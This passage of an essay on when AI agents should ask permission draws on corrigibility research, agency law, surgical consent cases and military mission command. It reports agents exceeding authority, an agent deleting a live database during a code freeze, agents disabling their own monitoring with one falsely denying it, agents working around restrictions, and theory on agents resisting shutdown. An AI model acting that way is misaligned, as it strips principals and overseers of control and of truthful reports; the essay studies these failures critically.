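Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study the same tension over a series of orders. At each step a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to comply. It does not know what she values, but it learns from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

A robot that correctly infers a person's preferences can provably always do better than one that follows every order, unless the person never makes mistakes. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The more mistakes the person made, the more the robot eventually gained by using its own judgement, although it also took longer to learn the person's preferences.

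These results assume that the robot's model of the person includes everything she cares about. Suppose the storage agent's model covers storage fees and tidiness but not lawsuits. When the employee tells it to keep a folder that looks worthless, it can only interpret the order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models left out something that mattered obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed slightly too much but still did better than those that obeyed blindly. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

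Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect a bad model. The robot obeys its first ten orders even when its model recommends otherwise. For each one, it checks whether it would have complied if that had been the first order it received. A robot with a sound model would nearly always have complied, so if the robot finds that it often would have disobeyed, it should distrust its model and keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

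*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in an agent's model of what people value can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey therefore argues for systems whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, for instance only that one small, verified module is correct.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Even an agent that reasons well might stop deferring once it has learned enough. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts an exchange on this between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that an uncertain agent defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, but that it can learn this by watching them and asking questions. He concludes that once the agent has learned all it can,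 it has no further use for their decisions, and that because it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime.

Each useful answer moves the agent down a row in the earlier table. After enough answers, the agent's estimate of the chance of harm has fallen from 20% to 1%, and the error rate it tolerates from the person has fallen from 43% to 3%. This is harmless if the agent has learned the right thing. In the essay's example of learning the wrong thing, an agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks which colour they like, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips.

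Russell replies that an agent which starts with a wide range of possibilities should never become certain of something so badly wrong, unless its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. As long as it has doubts, it will act cautiously and ask permission. Russell adds that "keep watching and learning" is an action that people may want to stop, so the off-switch argument applies to it too, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. And an agent whose final goal was only slightly wrong might still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

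Yudkowsky answers that the agent can stop asking without becoming certain. It stops when it expects that further evidence wouldn't be worth the effort, and its best guess at that point could still be far from what people want. The essay suggests that the two disagree mainly about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct.

Milli's robots with missing considerations are a small-scale example of such a model, since they couldn't learn about something they had no way to represent, however many orders they received. This partly supports Yudkowsky's worry, though it doesn't show that advanced systems would have the same limitation. For the agents people use now, the more immediate problem is that they stop gathering evidence much too early. In either case, an agent's willingness to be stopped should not depend entirely on its estimate of its own ignorance.

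Some researchers have looked for designs in which deference doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Thornley for an agent that has no preference between shorter and longer runs, and so has no reason to resist being switched off, however sure it is of its goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks the agent's goals in strict order, so that no amount of success on a lower goal can make up for failure on a higher one. If accepting correction ranks above finishing the task, the agent accepts correction no matter how confident it is about the task.

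### Authority as a separate ground

An agent that needs the finance manager's approval for an invoice may be in no doubt about what to pay. The argument for deferring anyway can be set out in steps:

1. Some decisions belong to a particular person or organisation. Whether to destroy a firm's customer records is for the firm to decide.
2. Anyone else may make such a decision only if whoever is entitled to it has handed it over.
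3. Handing it over is something that the entitled person does, for example by giving an instruction or adopting a policy.
4. A prediction that she would hand it over, however reliable, is not something she has done.
5. So an agent can be sure that an action is best, and sure that she would agree, and still have no right to take it.

In a workplace, few people would dispute the first two steps. Agency law defines authority in its own way, but the third step relies only on the ordinary idea that permission comes from someone. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, that predicting someone's consent is not the same as getting it.

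Suppose the storage agent is 99.99% sure that the employee's manager would approve the deletion. Asking still leaves the decision with the manager, though it takes a minute of the manager's time and will almost certainly change nothing. Consider a clerk who has always guessed correctly which payments the manager would approve and begins to release them without asking. Every payment is right, but the manager can no longer refuse one, attach a condition or change her mind, and she is responsible for payments she never saw. She could withdraw a permission she had given, but not one the clerk has only predicted, because she doesn't know that anyone is relying on it.

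The prediction is also about how the manager would answer a question she was never asked. Her answer would depend on what she was told, and a question that mentioned an unusual detail might lead her to think of something neither of them had considered.

Still, the premise has limits, because people rarely spell out everything they permit. An employee who asks an agent to book a flight has also permitted it to look up fares. The agent has to interpret her request to work out what she permitted. That differs from guessing what she would permit if asked, although the line can be hard to draw. For example, "Clear out the old customer files" plainly covers moving them off the live drive, but it is much less clear that it covers destroying them.

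Emergencies are a harder case for the premise. If a burst pipe is about to flood the server room and nobody answers the phone, most people would want an agent to shut the servers down. The agent would be relying on predicted consent, but only because it couldn't get actual consent and waiting would do serious damage. An agent that could have asked would not have that excuse. Some intrusions are also so slight that nobody minds them, such as a colleague borrowing a pen. Predicted consent can therefore excuse some actions, but it isn't equivalent to permission.

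Actual consent also requires that the person was informed, competent and free to refuse, and *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that a recorded approval does not show that these conditions were met. For example, a user may click "approve" on a prompt she hasn't read. An agent with an approval on file may therefore have weaker grounds for acting than it appears to have, especially if it chose how to describe the action.

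### What authority changes in the calculation

Deferring to authority can make results worse. With a 1% chance of harm and a person who errs 10% of the time, the agent in the earlier example gets 9.6 on average by acting and 8.88 by deferring. Each deferral therefore loses the principal an average of 0.72, before counting her time. She can avoid that loss by granting authority in advance, or accept it by declining to. *The Axiom of Consent* notes that a person may authorise a procedure instead of each decision, though permission in one area does not carry over to another. One question, such as "may I archive closed accounts without asking from now on?", can replace hundreds of later ones.

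Authority works better as a limit on which actions the agent may consider than as a factor in its calculations, with a penalty for lacking it. A large enough expected benefit would outweigh the penalty, and an overconfident agent tends to expect large benefits. Within the limit, the agent can use the value of information to decide what to ask.

Authority also better explains the case of the toddler in the car. The car needn't estimate how often toddlers are wrong, because a toddler has no right to decide whether to go to preschool. An adult passenger who asks to get out has a say, even if she is a poor judge of traffic.

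### How often agents exceed their authority

Tests of agents usually measure whether they finished a task or did any damage, but an agent can finish the task, do no damage and still exceed its authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages, which she hadn't asked it to do. They were all junk, so she has lost nothing of value.

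The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks from them. The agent could finish every task without overstepping, but nothing prevented it from overstepping, and it could consult a simulated principal at any time. Four models, each tested with different software and levels of reasoning effort, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. The researchers conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed what she authorised in one of them. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary work, because they modelled every task on a known failure and included some pressure to overstep.

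Agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%), though more thinking should have helped if they overstepped mainly because they misjudged what was best. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (17.6%). Agents may have learned to be suspicious of attacks without learning to notice when an action goes beyond their instructions.

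Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model and the kind of task. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask, and the more careful ones may have been both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

### Three incidents

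When an agent acts without authority, the incident can look like a misunderstanding. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether correct information about its principal's wishes would have prevented the mistake. If so, the agent guessed wrongly. If it lacked authority, the action would have been acceptable only with permission from someone entitled to give it. An agent that works around a restriction has already been refused permission, and has treated that refusal as a technical problem.

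In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app during a code freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building the app with the agent and said he had told it not to change any code without permission (The Register, 2025, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*). According to SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had been told to show all proposed changes first and that it had "panicked". A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, so it remains unclear why the agent deleted the database or what it thought the database was.

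Even if the agent had been right that the data was worthless, it lacked the authority to act, because Lemkin had reserved the decision for himself. He had worked with the agent for nine days before announcing the freeze, which withdrew a permission the agent had been using. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty, because a user can revoke consent partway through a task and the agent can continue as if it still had that consent.

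The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. The recovery reduced the damage, but the agent had still acted without permission.

**OpenAI, October 2026.** *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News) reports two cases, described by OpenAI, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

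The agents' main fault was acting without authority, rather than misjudging how much an instruction covered. Even if the people who gave the instructions would have been glad to see the monitoring out of the way, they would not normally be entitled to switch it off, because it exists partly to check on work done at their request. A clarifying question would therefore have helped only if it had gone to someone responsible for the monitoring.

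In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by outsiders. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Better information might not have prevented them. A month earlier, Anthropic had examined incidents in which Claude models behaved badly during cyberattack exercises. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Mistaking the exercise for a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behavior. Anthropic adds that the models never departed from their assigned exercises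 and in some cases tried to stop.

A conflict between instructions led an earlier OpenAI model to the same kind of failure. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had told the model to post some test results only on Slack, but the test's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the public instructions and bypassed restrictions on outside access. It may have been unsure which instruction applied, but it should have stopped when it met the restriction. Earlier models had met the same restriction and given up on that part of the task.

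In the off-switch game, a confident agent has a reason to proceed despite a block. It treats the block as evidence about whether the action is harmful, but this evidence is weak if most blocks are mistaken, which can happen when dangerous actions are rare. An agent that considered only the evidence could reasonably conclude that any particular block was probably a mistake. It should stop anyway, because the firm gave the reviewer the power to block actions, and it can tell a person if it thinks the block is mistaken.

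OpenAI responded to its model's behaviour partly by training the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which it had been bad at. OpenAI also built a monitor that checks an entire task for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can then make the decision the agent should have brought to her.

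## What agency law and professional rules require

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Examples include a shipping broker, a lawyer and an employee who pays the firm's bills. Courts have long had to decide which choices an agent should have referred to the principal. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the rules for human agents help us understand the problems AI agents raise. Those rules specify in some detail when an agent must ask the principal.

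### What an agent may do without asking

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is a summary of the American rules by legal experts. It is not a statute, but courts often rely on it. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to do so, and if that belief fits the principal's "manifestations", meaning what she has said or done.

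Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when it decides how to act. A driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense. Likewise, the storage agent may open folders and read the retention schedule without asking. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the agent must read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty to her. If the employee has always used "clear out" to mean "archive", the agent has authority to archive without asking.

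An agent can misread an instruction and still act within its authority, as long as the misreading was reasonable. Whether it acted within its authority can decide who pays when an employee loses files because of the mistake.

A Nebraska case in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024) shows how narrowly a court can read "necessary or incidental." Frank Koricic had his elderly mother's permission to sign medical papers for her, and had done so for years. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers without reading them, including an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The court held that he had authority to sign the papers the home required, but not the arbitration agreement, which was optional. An AI agent opening an account for a user faces the same problem when the sign-up page has optional boxes next to the required ones.

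Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within its actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. Kolt discusses this duty in connection with agents that know more than their principals. The agent has to notify the principal rather than ask a question, so it can often keep working.

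Authority can also end partway through a job. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the employee had typed an unambiguous "delete everything", and the agent then found the letter in folder 160 from a customer who is suing the firm. The agent should probably conclude that the firm no longer wants that folder deleted, keep the folder and tell her about the letter. A principal can also withdraw authority just by telling the agent, as Jason Lemkin did when he announced his code freeze to Replit's agent.

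### Approval after the fact

Section 4.01 covers ratification, in which a principal approves an act that an agent has already done without authority. The law then treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify in words or through conduct that shows she accepts the act, but she must know the material facts. If the storage agent deletes the folders and reports that it has "cleared out" the files, the employee does not ratify the deletion by replying "great" when she thinks they are in the archive.

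Ratification settles who is responsible for a deletion, but it doesn't restore the deleted records. An agent can't count on ratification in advance, although past approvals are some evidence of what the principal wants. If she knowingly accepts the same kind of deletion every month, the agent may reasonably infer that she wants it to continue.

Silence can sometimes count as approval. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia considered a document that could reasonably be read as letting agents make provisional contracts that would bind their principals unless the principals objected. The court held that a jury could infer agreement if the principals then failed to object within a reasonable time. The storage agent's holding folder works similarly, because the agent empties it after thirty days unless the employee objects. But the Australian agents had a document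 that arguably set up the arrangement. An agent has a much weaker claim to the employee's consent if it sets its own deadline and announces it in a message she never opens.

### Ambiguous instructions, by letter and by telephone

In the 1860s, an English merchant named Livingston wrote to a firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar below a certain price. He said that fifty tons more or less would not matter if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm could get only about 400 tons at that price, and sent it. Livingston refused the sugar because he had wanted a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, but the firm had understood that it could send the order in parts. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), the House of Lords ruled for the firm because the letter could be read either way and the firm had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading.

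An American court restated the rule in *Kinnear v. Powell*. If an agent in good faith adopts a permissible reading of ambiguous language, the principal cannot disown the result by saying he meant something else. The loss falls on the principal because he could have prevented the trouble by writing more clearly.

A century later, English judges expected more of agents. The Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983) concerned a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay when it receives specified documents. Indian buyers were using it to pay a Singapore company for cloves, and an Indian court blocked the payment after the buyers heard that the ship and its cargo were lost. Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that an agent can normally expect to act on its instructions without further inquiry. But he said that if an ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document,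 it may well be right for the agent to have it cleared up first, "if time permits", especially with modern communications.

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) quotes this passage and reconciles it with the older case. An agent that acts on an honest and reasonable reading is still protected, but only if it was reasonable to rely on that reading. Relying on it may not be reasonable if the ambiguity was obvious and the agent could easily have asked. An agent is not at fault for missing an ambiguity that no reasonable agent would have noticed, but an AI agent that overlooks an obvious one is not excused by its failure to see it.

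Courts can disagree about what is obvious. In a 1926 case that the UK Supreme Court also discusses, a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked about the mismatch. The House of Lords did not question the bank's duty to take reasonable care over its customer's instructions, but found that the bank had met it. What the agent already knows matters too. In *Shrewsbury v. Dupont Nat. Bank*, a cashier knew that the customs for sending money abroad had changed since the war. The court thought that, knowing this, he should at least have queried a cablegram if he found it ambiguous.

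The value of information helps explain why the duty to ask widens as communication gets cheaper, although judges do not calculate it. Suppose misreading an instruction would lose the principal $1,000. If asking by letter would delay the shipment long enough to lose $300, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a misreading is above 30%. If a telephone call costs $2, asking is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.2%. A merchant in Mauritius who had to ask by letter could therefore properly have resolved many doubts himself, while a successor with a telephone should call about them.

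However, technology has simplified sending questions more than answering them. An AI agent can send two hundred messages in a second, but the employee still has to read them. Judges have taken volume into account before. In a 1989 case about stolen client money, Lord Justice May pointed to the vast number of cheques that banks handle every day and expected a bank to hold one back for inquiry only rarely.

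### Doubts about wisdom and doubts about authority

*Philipp* itself concerned a clear instruction. In 2018, fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. She later sued, arguing that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no such duty, because she had authorised the payments and it was not the bank's job to judge whether they were wise.

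A bank has to make inquiries when a customer's agent, such as a company director, gives a payment instruction and the bank has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is stealing from the customer, because the customer may not have authorised the payment. Banks therefore have to question an instruction when they have good reason to doubt that the customer authorised it, but not merely because it looks unwise.

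The storage agent is often in the bank's position, since the employee is herself an agent of the firm. If she orders it to destroy customer records the day after the auditors ask to see them, asking her whether she is sure would achieve little, so the storage agent should ask someone else at the firm. As Mrs Philipp's two telephone calls suggest, confirmation prompts are also weak when the person has been deceived, because she will sincerely say yes.

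### Lawyers and their clients

Professional rules divide decisions between professionals and their clients. Under Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most American states have adopted in some form, the client sets the objectives and the lawyer consults her about the means. Some decisions are always the client's, including whether to settle a case and, in a criminal case, whether to plead guilty or testify. The lawyer may also take any action the client implicitly authorised by hiring him.

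Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed and to consult her reasonably about how to pursue her objectives. Under the official comments, whether the lawyer must consult her before acting depends on how important the action is and how feasible it is to reach her. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may have to object to a question immediately and explain later. The comments also allow a client to authorise specific actions in advance, and the lawyer can then rely on that permission without asking again until she withdraws it or circumstances change materially.

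The line between ends and means can be unclear because the same action can be either one. Deleting and archiving are two means to the same end if the employee only wants a tidy drive, but deletion is itself the end if she is responding to customers who asked the firm to erase their data. According to the comments, clients usually leave technical and tactical matters to their lawyers, while lawyers usually defer to clients about expense and harm to other people. An AI agent could adopt a similar default by choosing the file format itself but asking before it spends money or destroys something.

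### Surgeons who went beyond the agreed operation

Surgeons sometimes find a new problem while the patient is unconscious and cannot be asked. Wheeler compares three such cases in *The ear, the tube, and the testis. Operating without consent*. In one, *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a Canadian surgeon repairing a hernia found a badly diseased testicle and removed it. The patient sued, but the court held that the removal was necessary because leaving the testicle would have risked serious harm or death.

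In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), another Canadian case, the court instead found for the patient. According to Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy*, a doctor performing a Caesarean section found fibroid tumours in the patient's uterus and tied her fallopian tubes because he thought another pregnancy might endanger her health. The danger was not immediate, so he could have told her about the tumours when she woke and let her decide. A surgeon lost for the same reason in Wheeler's third case, from 1905. He had permission to operate on a woman's right ear, but found that the left was worse and operated on that one instead.

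In *Murray*, waiting to ask meant that the patient would have needed a second operation and another anaesthetic if she chose sterilisation, a far greater burden than answering a permission prompt. Tying her tubes at once might well have offered the better expected medical outcome, but the court protected her choice because she might have preferred to risk another pregnancy. The rules for lawyers and brokers are a closer match for most of an AI agent's work, since a firm's customer records don't warrant the same protection as a patient's body. But the medical cases show most clearly that an agent cannot take over someone else's decision merely because asking would be inconvenient.

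They also show that consent covers only what the person agreed to. In Mondaq's *Samaira Kohli vs Dr D Manchanda*, India's Supreme Court held that consent to a diagnostic procedure did not allow a doctor to remove the patient's uterus, even though the doctor thought it would benefit her. In *Chambers v. Nottebaum*, a patient had agreed to an operation on the understanding that it was simple and safe, but a later diagnosis showed that it was difficult and dangerous. Because the patient was still awake and there was no emergency, the original consent was not enough. A user who has approved an AI agent's plan for a quick clean-up is in a similar position if the agent then discovers that the files belong to a live system.

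Agency law makes allowance for emergencies. Kolt explains that the Restatement lets an agent bring in a subagent without permission when it can't reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. In *Drummond v Wood*, an early American case, a ship's master arrived in Calcutta with a cargo of wine and instructions to sell it at a set price or leave it with a particular trading house. He found no buyer, and the trading house had failed. The court thought it would have been "a gross abuse" to hand the wine over to bankrupts just because his instructions named them.

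### Four tests and the storage case

These rules and cases suggest that an agent should work out whose decision it is, whether a reasonable agent would notice the doubt, whether it can reach the person entitled to decide, and whether waiting would do serious harm. The agent should not simply tally the answers. If the decision is its own, it need not ask. If the decision belongs to someone else, the agent needs either that person's permission or an emergency, and trouble or expense alone does not make an emergency.

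For the storage agent, the tests give different answers as the facts change:

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The employee is at her desk, and "clear out" could mean either thing | Ask "delete or archive?" |
| She is on a flight until tomorrow, and nothing depends on today | Sort the folders and wait for her |
| She is on a flight, and the drive is failing | Copy the folders somewhere safe, tell her, and delete nothing |
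| She has always meant "archive" by "clear out" | Archive the folders and report |
| She clearly wants them deleted, but only the records manager may approve that | Ask the records manager |

In the second row, a day's delay might cost the firm a few dollars in storage fees. That is not an emergency, just as the extra anaesthetic was not one in the *Murray* case. In the third row the emergency is real, but it only justifies the agent doing what is needed to protect the files, not guessing whether she wanted them deleted.

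If the agent could reach the employee only by a letter that took weeks, *Ireland v Livingston* would protect it whichever reasonable reading it chose. Even then, archiving would be the safer choice, because under section 2.02 the agent must read its instructions in light of its duty to the principal, and she can still delete the files later.

### Does the law fit AI agents?

None of these rules applies directly to an AI agent. According to the Restatement, a computer program is "at present" only an instrument of the person who uses it. Kolt notes that scholars disagree about whether this should change, and uses agency law to analyse AI agents without claiming that it governs them. If software were treated as a true legal agent, a firm might try to escape responsibility for the software's worst mistakes, because principals can often disown what an agent did without authority. Simon Chesterman,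 whom Kolt quotes, makes a similar objection.

The most important difference between human and AI agents is what makes them obey. A lawyer who settles a case without asking risks a lawsuit, his licence and his reputation, but an AI agent has no money, licence or career to lose. Another scholar cited by Kolt points out that programming an AI agent to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that an AI agent's failures often come from a lack of competence, not motivation. The threat of a penalty would not help when an agent fails to notice that it should ask.

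The usual reply is that the penalty can fall on people. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law exists partly to keep people from escaping the consequences of what they do through agents. Kolt would divide liability among the people who design, operate and use AI agents. A developer that has to pay when its agent should have asked has good reason to train it to ask. A developer can also retrain or withdraw a model that keeps overstepping, which is a rough substitute for taking away a licence. The developer can correct every copy at once, but until it does, every copy makes the same mistake.

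Liability could also push developers towards over-asking, since each click on "approve" would help them blame the user. Section 8.06 of the Restatement suggests a remedy. It lets a principal's consent excuse a breach of loyalty only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement. If courts applied the same conditions to permission prompts, a developer would gain little from a user's approval of an unexplained line of code.

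The strain that speed and volume put on these duties is a harder problem. Kolt warns that monitoring may fail when agents work faster than people can follow. Speed also partly helps, because it gives an agent more time to wait for a reply. If it does a week's filing in ten minutes, it can wait until the next morning and still finish four days early. Standing permission to archive closed accounts would also help. Under Section 8.06, a principal can consent to a specified type of transaction that they could expect in the ordinary course of the work, but permission to do "anything that seems sensible" would be too vague.

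Volume remains a problem even for an AI agent as careful as a person. A clerk who makes twenty judgement calls a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes one mistake in a five-day week. An AI agent with the same error rate that makes 10,000 calls a day makes a hundred mistakes daily. A court might find each mistake reasonable, but the firm would still have a serious problem. Developers may therefore have to hold AI agents to a higher standard than human agents, at least for irreversible actions.

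The duty to inform also depends on what an agent knows, and Kolt points out that researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows". Courts could instead rely on what the agent should have known. If the log records that the agent opened the letter in folder 160, a court could decide that it should have told the employee without settling whether it understood the letter.

Researchers have begun to draw on these doctrines when designing AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) presents authority as one of the main ways to limit what an agent does, including when the principal never specified the precise act. This is useful for open-ended goals, such as Kolt's example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying products, customers or methods. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes using insights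 from agency law to train a model's behaviour, without making the model a legal person. It criticises Kolt for not explaining how developers could put the legal ideals into practice.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this debate relies heavily on the common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law. The objection also applies to the cases here, which come from England, Canada, Australia, India and the United States and so share the English legal tradition. The practical tests may well apply more widely than the doctrines, but developers would have to check them against other legal systems before building them into a product sold worldwide.

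A court has months to weigh evidence from both sides when it judges whether an agent acted reasonably, while the agent has to decide in seconds and usually hears only from the person giving the order. A firm can make the agent's decision easier by writing down which records it may delete, who can approve deleting others, and how long it should wait for an answer.

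## Military mission command and commander's intent

Under mission command, senior officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. Armies have long had to write instructions for people who can't call back with a question. A company commander may lose radio contact an hour after receiving an order, then find that the bridge she was told to cross is gone or that the enemy isn't where she expected. She has to decide quickly, and she knows more about the situation than the officer who wrote the order.

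Mission command grew out of Prussian army reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan could be trusted once the main armies met. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders and leave tactical details to the officers on the spot. The Germans called this *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics", and wrote it into their regulations in 1888. *Multinational Mission Command* (Sjøgren and Nilsson, 2025) reports that NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022.

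### Intent, orders and initiative

The current American doctrine is the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), which defines the commander's intent as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions the commander wants at its end. Subordinates should be able to act on it without further orders, even when the plan fails. Mission orders specify the results to achieve and leave the method to the subordinate. Disciplined initiative is a subordinate's duty to use her own judgement, within the limits of the intent, when her orders no longer fit the situation.

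An intent statement may include a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose explains how the operation serves the wider campaign. Key tasks are what the whole force must do even if the plan changes, such as controlling a particular hill. The end state describes how the commander wants to leave friendly forces, the enemy, the terrain and civilians. The statement should be at most a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can easily remember.

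In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant asked William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army, push deep into enemy territory and damage the South's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later, promising to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant could tell from the reply that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted in with the others. Modern officers call such a reply a back brief.

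Commanders set limits along with their intent. Rules of engagement govern when soldiers may use force, and control measures, such as boundaries on a map, stop units from getting in each other's way. The commander also lists the information she needs immediately for decisions she expects to make. The Army wants this list to be short because staff can remember and act on it more easily, and because demands for every detail discourage initiative. Subordinates must also report "exceptional information", meaning anything the commander would have listed if she had foreseen it. If they are unsure whether something qualifies, they should report it.

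### When a subordinate may depart from an order

A subordinate should follow her orders until she realises they no longer suit the situation. She then considers whether a different action would serve her commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting other units. If time permits, she describes the new situation to her commander and recommends what to do. If she can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, she must act and report as soon as she can. If she is unsure whether to call or act, the Army tells her to act, provided she can stay within the intent.

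In Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* (2017), General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, described an officer who has orders to destroy the enemy on Hill 101 but finds them on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 without calling his boss to ask "mother may I", and he called this "disciplined disobedience".

The officer changes only the task, and he must still follow the rules of engagement on Hill 102. The U.S. Army also tells commanders not to defend subordinates who act outside the intent. By the same reasoning, an AI agent may replace one method with another, but it may not override a restriction such as a ban on deleting files, however well it understands the goal.

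Initiative can also do harm when other people depend on the plan. In May 1940, German armoured columns had to pass through the Ardennes forest on a tight timetable. Some junior leaders chose their own routes, which caused so much trouble that General von Kleist threatened offenders with the death penalty. Once the columns reached the river Meuse, commanders expected those same leaders to use their initiative constantly. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre therefore recommends that soldiers train under both loose and tight command and learn to switch between them. An AI agent may also need tight control, such as when it moves folders that another team's software is copying.

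Even when communications are good, the Army wants subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. An agent could safely follow this rule only for actions it can undo.

### Does the intent get through?

Lawrence Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested whether officers act as their commanders intend when a plan breaks down. Four US Army battalion commanders each received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week writing their companies' orders and briefed their battalion commander on them.

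Shattuck then gave each company commander two situation reports. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion's larger purpose. In the other, it had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders, who had already told Shattuck what they expected in each case, judged the company commanders' answers.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers (53%) as matching their intent. In three of those, the company commander had misread the information and matched by luck. In three more, the company commander's decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, but he accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, 11 of the 32 answers matched (34%).

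The successful officers referred to the intent statement, which the unsuccessful ones generally didn't do. Some of the unsuccessful officers would not act without more information. Others kept to their assigned task even though a nearby event endangered the larger goal. Officers also disagreed with their battalion commanders about what standard terms such as "delay" meant. They had served under those commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the length of service had no apparent effect on how well they did.

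The study is small. Even if the 32 answers were independent, the true rate of matching could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 69%. The officers were also doing an exercise at their base, not fighting. An answer can differ from what the commander expected and still serve his purpose, so the 34% may be too harsh a measure. The results show that an intent statement can fail to guide trained professionals who have had a week to study it, but they don't show that detailed orders would have worked better, because Shattuck had no comparison group with such orders.

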